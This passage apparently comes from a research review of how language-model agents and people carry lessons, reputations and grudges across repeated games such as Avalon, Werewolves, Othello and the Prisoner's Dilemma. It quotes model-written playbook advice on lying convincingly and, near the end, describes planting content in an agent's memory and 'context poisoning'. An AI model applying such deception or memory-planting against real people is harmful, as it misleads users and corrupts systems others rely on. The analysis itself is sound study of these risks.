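P(a) = exp( V(a)/τ ) / Σ exp( V(b)/τ ), summed over the legal moves b

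Difference = average of [ P(chosen move) − P(greedy move) ]

The number τ controls how sharply the shares favor the best move. The second measure, Greedy Trap Avoidance, is the fraction of traps in which the player chose a better move than the greedy one. A trap is a position where the best move beats the greedy one by a set margin, which is 1 in CircleCat.

Here is an invented CircleCat position with only three legal walls, taking τ as 2.

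| Wall | Steps added | Exits removed | Cells cut off | V | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the cat (greedy) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| In a gap farther away | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| On the far side of the board | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

The best wall beats the greedy one by 3.4, so this position is a trap. A player who fills the gap avoids the trap and gains 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58. A player who builds on the far side also avoids it but gains only 0.03. The second measure gives these two players the same score, so the study needs both measures. The first measure depends on τ, and with τ at 1, filling the gap would gain 0.89.

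### What practice did for people and agents

Guo and colleagues recruited 32 master's and doctoral students who reported no recent experience with the game they played, and collected 709 games. After filtering out incomplete or invalid sessions, they kept 12 people for Four in a Row, 11 for Othello and 9 for CircleCat, still a total of 32. They do not say how many of the 709 games they kept. Each person finished at least 11 games.

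The median player improved on both measures within the first ten games, although the CircleCat results were noisier. The researchers also compared each person's first three games with their last three on skills specific to each game:

- In Four in a Row, all 12 people chose the solver's best column more often and made better use of the center early on, and 11 improved in critical positions.
- In Othello, 10 of 11 improved in critical positions. Only 7 of 11 got better at keeping more legal moves than the opponent.
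- In CircleCat, all 9 got better at lengthening the cat's escape and removing exits, and 8 got better at shrinking the area it could reach.

If practice had no effect and each person was equally likely to get better or worse, 12 out of 12 people would improve in about 1 in 4,000 experiments, and 7 or more out of 11 would improve in about 27 percent of experiments. The evidence of learning is therefore strong for most of these skills but weak for legal moves in Othello.

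Better moves rarely led to more wins. Between a person's first and last ten games, the median win rate rose from 0 to 10 percent in Four in a Row, stayed at 0 in Othello, and stayed at 20 percent in CircleCat.

Guo and colleagues then tested four self-improving agents: EvoTest, ReasoningBank, CEL and EvolveR. CEL, from *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), rewrites a rulebook and a strategic playbook between plays. EvolveR distills its past attempts into general principles and retrieves them later. Guo and colleagues report 128 plays for each agent, but their curves and win rates cover only 75 plays of each of the three games.

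The agents' gains did not last. An agent might avoid greedy moves for a while and then return to them, and the more specific skills regressed in the same way. None of the four agents won any of its last ten games in any of the three environments, although EvolveR had won one of its first ten games in Four in a Row and one of its first ten in CircleCat.

The contrast with people is real, but probably smaller than it looks. A median over 9 to 12 people is smoother than a single agent's results, so the human curve would look steadier even if each person were just as erratic. The counts of individuals who improved are more convincing. People averaged only about 22 games each, and nobody came back a month later, so the study can't show that their gains were permanent.

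The study also had no baseline without memory, so the agents' lessons may have done nothing, or may have helped a little while the model's mistakes hid the benefit. Guo and colleagues do not name the model behind the agents, so it is hard to say whether a stronger one would do better.

### Four ways for a lesson to fail

To find out why the agents didn't improve, the researchers read records of play from around game 50, when the agents had already written themselves a lot of advice. They sorted the failures into four levels, each depending on the ones before it.

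1. *Simulation*: the agent misjudges what its move will do. In Four in a Row, CEL announced that a piece would complete a vertical line of four. It didn't, and the opponent won.
2. *Evaluation*: the agent fails to compare where its possible moves lead. In CircleCat, CEL blocked one of two open exits beside the cat while noting that the other was still open.
3. *Turning advice into a procedure*: the agent has a good principle but doesn't apply it in time. CEL's notes recommended sealing passages shared by several escape routes, yet it waited until the cat was one step from the edge.
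4. *Integrating experience*: the agent repeats a mistake that it has already reflected on. After that loss, CEL's notes grew by about a tenth. In the next game, the cat escaped through the same cell.

In the clearest example, a ReasoningBank agent played Black in Othello. Before game 50, its memory store held a sound rule to check, for each open corner, whether the opponent could take it on the next move. Late in the game, with two legal moves left, the agent wrote that it should work through the concrete sequences and not rely on general principles. It then had to pass twice because it had no legal moves, and it lost 12–24. In its reflection, the agent noted that it had talked about denying corners but had still let White take them.

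In game 51, the agent again had its rules about corners, and it correctly wrote that the main question was which move would leave Black able to keep playing. It had to pass at the same two points as before and lost 11–25.

A correct rule in the prompt was therefore not enough, and it is less clear what would have been. By the time the agent had two legal moves left, both may have led to a pass, in which case its real mistake came much earlier. Guo and colleagues raise this possibility when they use games 50 and 51 to illustrate the fourth level, but they also use game 50 to illustrate the second level and game 51 to illustrate the third. The levels usefully describe what went wrong, but they have not been tested as explanations. A simple test would be to give the agent a program that lists both players' legal moves after any move it is considering. If the agent still ran out of moves, poor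 simulation would not be the main problem.

The choice of games also limits the findings. Guo and colleagues tried others, including 2048 and Sudoku, but kept three that suited their measures. Greedy moves lead to worse results in all three, so the findings may not apply to games where players learn something else from experience, such as how a particular opponent bluffs. The researchers also chose to exclude agents whose weights had been trained on these games. Work on LaMer, the training method described earlier, suggests that such agents might make better use of a failed game.

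### Playbooks from other games

There is some evidence that learning transfers between games, but it is difficult to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained CEL on Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and then tested it on Minesweeper. It won 46.9 percent of games, compared with 25.8 percent for an untrained model that had the rules. But the training had changed the model's weights, and the agent wrote a new rulebook as it played Minesweeper. The result therefore suggests that a habit of reasoning transferred, but gives little evidence about whether written lessons transfer.

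*Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), an anonymous paper submitted for review, tests written lessons more directly. Social Gym is a collection of 21 social games in which the rules decide who wins, and SPARTAN is a method for learning from them. A model plays games, usually 30, against copies of itself. It then reads the transcripts, including every player's secret moves, and writes a playbook. In later games, one side's prompts start with this playbook, while the other side plays without one.

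The instructions ask for advice on deception, detection, persuasion, managing information, coalitions and timing, and tell the model not to refer to particular games by number. GPT-5-mini's playbook from Werewolves includes these suggestions:

- Choose one believable persona and make every statement and vote fit it.
- Combine a lie with a fact that others can check.
- Stay vague instead of inventing a detail that someone could disprove.

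The researchers first tested each playbook in the game that produced it. In these games, a minority with a secret plays against a majority. The Resistance is Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret location. The table gives the percentage of games each side won with and without the first playbook.

| Game | Minority, without | Minority, with | Majority, without | Majority, with |
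|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 23 | 50 | 77 | 50 |
| Spyfall | 20 | 36 | 80 | 80 |
| The Resistance | 30 | 23 | 70 | 67 |

On average, the playbook raised the minority's win rate from 24 to 36 percent and lowered the majority's from 76 to 66 percent. The model then revised its playbook three times using new games. The minority's average was then 36, 43 and 35 percent, so it did not improve steadily with more reflection.

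Playbooks from other games had similar effects. All four raised the werewolves' win rate by 10 to 27 percentage points, and the one from The Resistance raised it to 50 percent, the same rate as with the werewolves' own playbook. The same four playbooks lowered the villagers' win rate by 13 to 43 points.

The researchers conclude that a playbook helps whichever side is structurally weaker. That fits Werewolves and Spyfall, but not Undercover, a game in which a few players get a slightly different secret word from everyone else and try to blend in. GPT-5-mini won only 17 percent of games on the side of those few players, the lowest baseline, and every playbook from another game lowered that rate by 10 to 13 points.

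The opposite effects on the two sides may also be partly due to chance in the baseline games. Each comparison uses 30 games, so the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points, and both sides share the same 30 baseline games. If the werewolves were unlucky in those games, a useless playbook would seem to help them and hurt the villagers. For the same reason, the agreement among the four playbooks is weaker evidence than it looks.

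Another possible explanation is that the playbook suits liars, though results from Qwen3-32B suggest this is not the whole explanation. With GPT-5-mini, the weaker side was also the deceptive one, and a villager who carefully manages a persona may look guilty. But when Qwen3-32B played The Resistance against itself, the spies were the stronger side and won 87 percent of games. Its own playbook lowered the spies' win rate to 67 percent and raised the loyal side's from 13 to 47 percent.

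There was no placebo, such as an equally long text of unrelated advice, so the effect of the lessons can't be separated from the effect of putting several paragraphs about strategy at the start of the prompt. This control is especially important because a playbook from The Resistance worked as well in Werewolves as the werewolves' own.

### Where the effect disappeared

The Resistance was one of only two games in which Qwen3-32B clearly benefited from its own playbook. In Werewolves, Spyfall, Undercover and Chameleon (another game about a secret word), its results hardly changed. The model often repeated the previous speaker almost word for word, and kept doing so after noting the habit in its playbook. This resembles the third failure level that Guo and colleagues describe.

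The other exception was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Qwen3-32B's first playbook raised its win rate over five rounds from 13 to 58 percent by recommending cooperation until the last round and then defection. A model can follow that advice without persuading anyone. Much smaller models followed it too. In one of the two seats, Qwen2.5-3B raised its win rate against Qwen3-32B from 7 to 77 percent. The advantage would disappear if both players followed the playbook, because they would both defect in the last round and tie.

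The researchers also gave six other models a playbook that GPT-5-mini had written from four other games, and had them play The Resistance against GPT-5-mini. As spies, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini won 13 to 24 percentage points more often with the playbook. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate did not change, and Gemma3-27B and GPT-4o did slightly worse. According to the paper's text, no model's win rate on the loyal side changed by more than 5 points, but the paper's figure shows Gemma3-27B falling from 43 to 33 percent.

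Model size alone doesn't explain this pattern, because Qwen3-4B gained more than the larger Qwen3-32B. The gain also depends on the opponent. With a playbook written by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini's win rate as a spy rose 17 points against itself but fell 10 points against GPT-4o. So a playbook may contain advice about one kind of opponent even when its wording is general.

### Habits that people carry between games

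People also carry behavior from one game to another, without written advice. In *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016), people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under conditions that either supported or discouraged cooperation. Everyone then played a set of one-off games with other rules. Those from the cooperative conditions were more generous, more trusting, and more willing to punish selfishness. The effect was strongest among people who relied on rules of thumb.

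These people carried over a general inclination, which persisted in games where generosity earned them nothing. SPARTAN's playbooks contain explicit tactics, and the experiments count wins, so the experiments could easily miss such a change. An agent that had spent 30 games learning to lie in Werewolves might also become less generous in a game where lying is useless. Researchers could test this by giving the agent its Werewolves playbook and asking it to divide money with a stranger.

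## Remembering other players: reputation, trust and retaliation

The guide to the Slay the Spire 2 boss that removes cards on fixed turns stays accurate however many agents use it, because the boss never changes its schedule. Notes about other players go out of date more easily, because those players can react to what others expect of them. If Bob learns that Alice expects him to go quiet when he is evil, he can start talking more. He may also betray her less often because he knows she will remember, so her memory can help her even before she retrieves anything from it.

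An agent's memory of another player can help it predict what that player will do and can also give that player a reason to act differently. Reputation, meaning what players expect of one another from earlier games, involves both effects. How much the second effect matters depends on whether the players are in one long game or a series of separate ones.

### One long game or many separate ones

Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each does better by defecting.

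Now suppose that the points add up over many rounds, that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. Bob's expected total is:

- if he always cooperates: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)
- if he defects at once: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is 0.5 or more. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7. Cooperation works even between entirely selfish players, but they need to remember what happened. As *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains, players with no memory can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability.

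In a series of separate Avalon games, a win in game 7 doesn't count toward game 8. If Alice cares only about winning game 8, punishing Bob for game 7 gains her nothing and may make her lose. If she cares about her total over fifty games, those games are in effect rounds of one long game, and punishing him can be worthwhile. Whether an agent has reason to punish therefore depends on the goal it has been given. Ellawela's prompts give a good player the goal of working out who is evil and making the missions succeed, and don't mention a total across games.

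Alice can still use game 7 as evidence, but its strength depends on why Bob betrayed her. In Avalon, players draw new roles each game. If Alice is a loyal servant, two of the other four players are evil, so before play begins Bob has a 50 percent chance of being evil in game 8, whatever he was in game 7. But if Bob had been free to keep his word and chose not to, his betrayal would be some evidence about what he will do next time.

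### Grudges between games of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their moves in secret, and luck plays no part. Nobody can win without allies, but the rules don't enforce alliances. Players call a sudden betrayal a stab, and they have long argued about whether a stab in one game should affect the next.

*The Ethics of Diplomacy* (2020), a series on a hobby blog, says that "each game should stand alone". It treats two practices as offenses: cross-game vengeance, which is revenge in a second game solely for what someone did in the first, and cross-game favors, which are help in one game in exchange for help in another. It accepts, though, that people find it hard not to distrust someone who has betrayed them before. In *Meta-Gaming and Diplomacy*, Agar reproduces a European ethics oath that forbids revenge for a betrayal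 in any other game. He objects to trading favors across games because every player is supposed to start with the same chance of winning.

*Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* argues for holding grudges from one game to the next. Its writer often played against the same people. When Turkey betrayed the writer in one game, the writer gave territory to Germany, Turkey's biggest rival, and used the remaining forces to support German attacks. Turkey fell from near the top to a distant third. The writer also did very badly, but expected everyone to be more wary of betraying them next time. The writer admits acting more out of rage than calculation. One commenter replied that such tactics had seemed wrong in their own group, and that Diplomacy is more fun when everyone tries to win the current game.

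The two sides disagree mainly about whether the games are connected. The writer treated each game as a round of one long game, in which a punishment that hurts the punisher now can help them later. The oath makes the games separate, so the same punishment is just bad play. Either arrangement can work if everyone knows about it beforehand. There is also a fairness argument for the oath, because a grudge affects players who had nothing to do with it. If Alice attacks Bob over an old game, Bob's neighbors gain an advantage they did not earn, and the players on the other side of the board are worse off.

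Agar also describes "internal" meta-gaming, a type of carry-over in which a player may, without telling anyone, attack an opponent who seems weak or who stabbed them last time. Agar considers this human nature and undetectable, so nobody can police it. It includes both prediction and revenge, which are hard for an observer to tell apart.

With a language-model agent, a researcher can rerun the same decision without the note about the old stab to see whether the note made a difference. The researcher can then rerun it with the note restored and an added instruction that the players will never meet again. If Alice now leaves Bob alone, she was probably trying to influence his future behavior. If she still attacks, she may be predicting another stab or retaliating out of habit, and the researcher can check whether the attack improves her chance of winning.

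### Fifty games of Avalon with the same five players

Ellawela ran 188 games of Avalon in four sets. In the main set, five agents named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row with memory. Two more sets, one with memory and one without, each contained ten games for every group size from five to ten players. The last 18 games varied how long the model reasoned before each decision. At the start of a game with memory, each agent received its last three self-assessments and all its accumulated observations about the other players. The agents had written these after learning the roles, so a note about Bob could include whether he had been evil.

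The agents described the same player differently depending on that player's role. The table shows how often two common words appeared in the agents' notes over the 50 games. It covers the three players whose figures Ellawela breaks down by role.

| Player | "Straightforward", good | "Straightforward", evil | "Subtle", good | "Subtle", evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
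| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

Each player would be good in about 30 of the 50 games on average, which would explain a modest imbalance but not 27 to 0. The pattern for "subtle" is weaker and is absent for Alice.

The agents already knew the roles when they wrote these notes, so the notes may not show that they learned to recognize how each player behaves in each role, as Ellawela suggests. Once Alice learns that Bob was lying all game, she could naturally call him "subtle" even if he played exactly as he does when he is good. A better test would have the agents describe each other before the roles are revealed and check whether their descriptions predict who was evil.

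The agents referred to their memories during play. A keyword search of the discussions found 105 references to past behavior. The keywords included "previous" and "usually", which might also refer to an earlier mission in the same game, so the number of references to earlier games may be lower. Some references were clearly to earlier games. In game 23, for example, Eve wanted Alice and Bob on the first mission because that pair "historically plays a bit more conservatively".

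To see whether reputation affected who got onto teams, Ellawela counted favorable words such as "trustworthy" and "solid" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice received 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana took 150 places on approved missions, 46 percent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve took. Leaders can pick themselves, but the gap was still 38 percent when Ellawela excluded those places.

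### Did reputation cause the gap?

A lucky run of good roles may have contributed to Alice's reputation, since good players attract kinder descriptions, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Alice received 2.6 times as many favorable words as Eve. If only good players received these words, and all at the same rate, Alice would have needed a good role in about 18 of the first 20 games and Eve in only 7. The chance that a given player gets a good role in at least 18 of 20 games is below 1 in 200.

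Luck in who got good roles would probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two pairs in the later games. Good players may get onto more teams whatever their reputation, but over 30 games the pairs' shares of good roles would typically differ by only about 10 percentage points. Even if being good put a player on one extra mission per game, that difference would produce a gap of about 0.1 missions per player per game, compared with the actual gap of about 0.8.

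The more serious problem is that all five agents were the same model. Alice and Eve differed only in their names, seats, roles and, later, the contents of their memory stores, so at the start there were no differences in character for the others to discover. In game 3, having seen two games, Bob wanted Alice and Diana on the first mission because both "tend to play pretty straightforwardly early". Alice and Diana went on to have the best reputations.

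This early preference has at least two possible explanations. One is that the model favors some names over others (Eve, for example, is the eavesdropper in textbook cryptography). In that case, Alice would get more places even if nobody remembered anything. Another is that first impressions reinforced themselves, since a player who goes on more missions has more chances to look reliable. Memory would then be a cause of the gap, but the others could learn almost nothing about Alice from her reputation.

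A researcher could separate these explanations by running the same series with empty memory stores, and again with the names swapped. The study includes ten five-player games without memory, but Ellawela does not report who got onto the teams in them. The 46 percent figure is a correlation from one series of games, with two players in each group.

### Warnings and win rates

Some agents argued against using reputations at all. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if one of the trusted players was evil this time. Eve agreed and suggested sending Bob and Charlie instead. Their reasoning was sound, because Alice's good record does not make her less likely to draw an evil role. Bob and Eve also stood to benefit from this advice, since they had the two lowest reputations at game 20. According to Ellawela, such warnings eventually became standard practice. The paper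 illustrates this with quotations from one game and gives no counts, so it is unclear whether the warnings narrowed the gap.

Memory might help one side more than the other. The next table shows how many of ten games evil won at each group size.

| Players | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| **All 60 games** | **40** | **48** |

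Evil did worse with memory at four of the six group sizes. This makes some sense because the good side has more to learn about the other players, while evil players already know who is who. But a gap of at least eight wins between the two sets would arise about 15 percent of the time if memory had no effect, even if the games were independent, which games with shared memory are not. The drop from nine wins to five with nine players is no more conclusive, because ten games is a small sample and this is the largest of six differences.

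An agent's memory of how evil players generally behave may matter more than its memory of any one player. Ellawela found that evil players let early missions succeed in 27 of 76 five-player games when the model reasoned briefly, and in 9 of 12 when it reasoned for longer. In six further games with brief reasoning, they never did. Suppose Alice, a servant, thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob is evil, and his first mission succeeds. If evil players allow this 36 percent of the time, the chance that he is evil falls to 0.36 / 1.36, or 26 percent. If they allow it 75 percent of the time, it falls only to 43 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because the study counts games and not individual players. Still, an agent that formed its expectations against opponents that reasoned briefly would be too quick to trust opponents that reason for longer.

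### When a longer record reduces cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models and found that a longer record often reduced cooperation, although the calculation at the start of this section might suggest that players who remember more will cooperate more.

They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict between individual and shared interests. In the Public Goods Game, players choose whether to pay into a pot that benefits everyone but returns less to each contributor than they put in. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one gains at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

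Two or three copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds together. The prompt told them to aim for a high total and stated the probability of another round, typically 99 percent. The researchers varied how many past rounds each agent could see, from 0 to 80, and ran every combination three times.

The agents played rounds of one interaction with the same partners, not separate games. They had no memory store and wrote no lessons. They saw an exact record of recent moves, and their points added up across rounds, so they had a strong reason to restore cooperation after it broke down.

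Liu and colleagues classify 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game as immune, because cooperation stayed at or above 95 percent as the record grew, and the other 18 as cursed. The threshold evidently does not apply when agents see no history, since agents in some immune combinations cooperated very little then. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for four combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
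|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 81.7 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-OSS-20B agents showed the curse clearly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated almost all the time when they could see one or two past rounds, but mostly defected when they could see five. Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long record keeps both visible. If Bob defects in round 10, an agent that sees two rounds can no longer see the defection by round 13, while one that sees 80 rounds still has it in its prompt at round 90, along with every act of retaliation since.

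The loss of cooperation also lowers the agents' scores. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2 percent of the time with two visible rounds and 9.5 percent with 80. Its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

The curse is less uniform than the count of 18 suggests. Mistral-7B's result in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as cursed, although the model still cooperated 85 percent of the time with the longest record. In the Trust Game, it cooperated little to begin with, and its rate fell only from 37.8 percent with two visible rounds to 34.8 percent with 80. Llama-3.3-70B was unaffected in three of the four games.

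Liu and colleagues also paired agents with different amounts of memory. In the Trust Game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner, which saw 80 rounds. When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played the Public Goods Game with two long-memory ones, it cooperated 33 percentage points more often than they did. A short memory therefore made agents more forgiving, but they also gave more than they got back.

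### Length, content and reasoning

Long prompts are harder for models to use, so the length of the record alone might have caused the drop in cooperation. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. With only two real rounds left, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The recovery was smaller when they kept more real rounds.

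This is good evidence that the content of the record matters more than its length, but it does not show that the agents were reasoning badly. An agent that sees 78 rounds of cooperation has a good reason to trust its partner, and one that sees 78 rounds of mutual defection has a good reason not to. The problem in the second case is that neither partner risks cooperating first, although both would gain if the other responded.

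Written reasoning often made the decline worse. Liu and colleagues ran the games again and had the models state only their choice. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated 100 percent of the time in the Trust Game, compared with 6.9 percent when it reasoned first. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation by up to 77 percentage points and Gemma-3-12B's by up to 65. These are each model's largest effects across the games, so the typical effect is smaller. The researchers noticed that the written reasoning often listed past defections, which may make it easier to justify another one.

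In the immune combinations, the models also used more language about the long term in their reasoning. In the cursed ones, as the record grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, while words about betrayal stayed about as frequent. To find out whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of such reasoning from the Public Goods Game and then tested the model in all four games. The table shows cooperation with 80 rounds visible.

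| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public Goods | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust Game | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The effect is large, and it carried over to three games that were not in the training examples. But 98 percent of those examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that the cooperative choice has a different label in each game, which rules out simple copying, but the model could still have learned a general tendency to cooperate. A model that thinks ahead should stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, so matches against such a partner would help show which of the two it learned.

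*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind, with a different model and no training. Its agents played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against programmed opponents. Generous opponents open by cooperating and occasionally forgive a defection, while extortionate ones open by defecting and return less cooperation than they receive. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The difference rose to 80 points when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt reminding it that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, so thinking about the long term made this agent more selective rather than just more cooperative overall.

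The reminder barely changed how Llama-3.1-8B played. With or without the reminder, the model cooperated slightly more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones. It was also more likely to cooperate after an opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A high cooperation rate can therefore mean either that an agent forgives sensibly or that it barely responds to what its partner does.

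### Limited memory in people

Liu and colleagues see a parallel in an experiment with people by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who studied how working-memory capacity affects cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As the title of their paper, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, indicates, they found an advantage in limited memory. According to Liu and colleagues, people with too long a memory held grudges and became overwhelmed by the details of the past.

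The resemblance is suggestive, but the causes may differ. People have to hold past rounds in mind while deciding, and they forget some of what they have seen. A model has an exact transcript in its prompt, which stays complete until the code removes part of it.

In the evolutionary models of *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, however, perfect memory leads to consistently higher cooperation than limited memory, especially when cooperation brings large benefits. These models concern how well players remember their payoffs, and they follow populations whose strategies change over time. They do not contradict the experiments with agents, because an agent with fixed weights and a long list of betrayals in its prompt is in a different situation.

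### Partners who change

A player who never meets the same partner twice can't retaliate against one who betrays them, but a public record lets the betrayer's next partner do so. Tewolde and colleagues compared *repetition* with *reputation* in the same four types of game, using six versions of language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents kept the same partner under repetition, while under reputation they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent moves. One version of reputation also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, so that an agent could tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one.

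In every case, agents saw up to three past rounds, and the chance of another round was 80 percent. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single round, no history | 0.07 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| New partners, with their own records | 0.32 |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 0.23 |

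In theory, selfish players could sustain full cooperation if they kept the same partner or saw the fuller reputation records, so a lack of incentive does not explain the weaker results. The agents seem to have used the records badly. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so an agent had little to gain from building a good reputation.

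The difference between the two types of record is small compared with the uncertainty in the results, so it is only weak evidence that the extra information did harm. In a further test with the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds, which fits the memory curse. It also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what one would expect from the incentives. An interaction with an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round lasts five rounds on average, so reputations had little time to form.

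Agents respond more sensibly to a simple score. Jung and colleagues had small open models play single rounds against strangers, and showed them each stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and the moves that had produced it. Models that reason before answering cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. The difference was 37 percentage points for models trained mainly to follow instructions. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the stranger's score, so the agents were not simply maximizing their points.

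The models also gave some weight to their own scores. The reasoning models cooperated about 12 points more when told that future opponents would see their choice. When the choice was private, they sometimes defected more often against a stranger with a perfect +5 than against one with +4, so a perfect reputation can make a player look easy to exploit.

In another of their experiments, five copies of a model played ten-round games in pairs until every pair had met, then repeated the whole cycle. Each agent could see the moves from earlier games, but not who had made them. It could therefore learn how the group tended to behave, but could not retaliate against a particular player for their moves in an earlier game.

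In some groups, the researchers instructed two of the five agents to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. With reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated about 9 points more than agents in a group without these instructions. With instruction-following models, they cooperated about 10 points less, perhaps because the two instructed agents tolerated defection. These averages cover only three reasoning models and two instruction-following ones, and one reasoning model's cooperation hardly changed.

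It is unclear how much of this came from memory of earlier games. Two of each ordinary agent's four partners were determined cooperators, so the agent could have been responding to what they did in the current game. Running the same groups with the earlier records hidden would show how much the anonymous history added.

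## How carried-over memory can make later behaviour worse

Many of the notes in earlier sections did not help the agents that carried them. Others left an agent worse off than an empty store would have, as when SPARTAN's playbooks lowered the villagers' win rate in Werewolves. "Worse" can mean that the agent plays less well, or that it behaves in ways its designers tried to prevent, such as helping with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Most research on harm from memory concerns the second kind, and most of it comes from office work, programming and customer service rather than games.

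### The argument for concern

Suppose that Alice, as a loyal servant, approves Bob's first team without discussion. Good wins, and she stores the advice "approve the first team quickly." Three games later Bob is the Assassin, and she follows her own advice. One such case could be bad luck. The argument that it is a general problem has four premises:

1. Agents imitate the successes in their memory.
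2. The signal that marked those cases as successes was narrow, so it left out something important.
3. The later situation differs from the earlier one in a way that matters.
4. Nobody reviews the store in between.

If all four premises hold, the agent repeats an action where it does harm. It may then store the new case too, and find two examples next time instead of one. This can happen without an attacker or any change to the model's weights. But the argument fails if any premise is false. For example, if nothing important has changed since the earlier game, copying an old success is the intended use of the memory.

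### Four faults in a stored item

Stored items can be bad in different ways, and a check that catches one fault may miss the others.

- *A false record*: Alice's store has Bob as the minion in game 6, when he was Merlin. Comparing the record with the game log exposes the error.
- *A true record, wrongly generalized*: Bob was quiet and evil in game 5, so Alice concludes that he is evil whenever he is quiet. The log confirms the record, so the fault shows up only in games where he was quiet and good.
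- *A lesson that rewards the wrong thing*: if the code scored Alice by how quickly the table agreed on teams, she could learn to approve every team. The lesson is right about the score, so someone has to compare the score with the real goal.
- *Planted content*: another party gets text into the store, perhaps by saying something that the agent will later summarize. Bob might keep telling the table that quiet players are always evil, hoping that the others write it down. The text may look perfectly sensible, so it helps to know where it came from.

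Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list planted content as a risk of persistent memory, because text from an ordinary interaction can influence later sessions. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, and they note that existing studies do not establish how common the problem is in deployed systems.

Removing all four faults would not make memory harmless. The long histories that fed retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma were accurate.

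### False notes in Pokémon

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes false records in the memory of an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and played Pokémon Blue, a long adventure game. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the code compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same material to point out mistakes.

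At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants a special tea that does not exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to him.

The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false statements about the game that spread through the agent's goals and summaries. These could take a very long time to undo. In one example, the agent planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move. In others, instead of finding the way out, it deliberately let its whole team faint, which returned it to the nearest healing center but lost it half its money.

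Some of these fixations came from the second copy of Gemini. A reviewer that runs on the same model and reads the same notes is likely to make the same mistakes.

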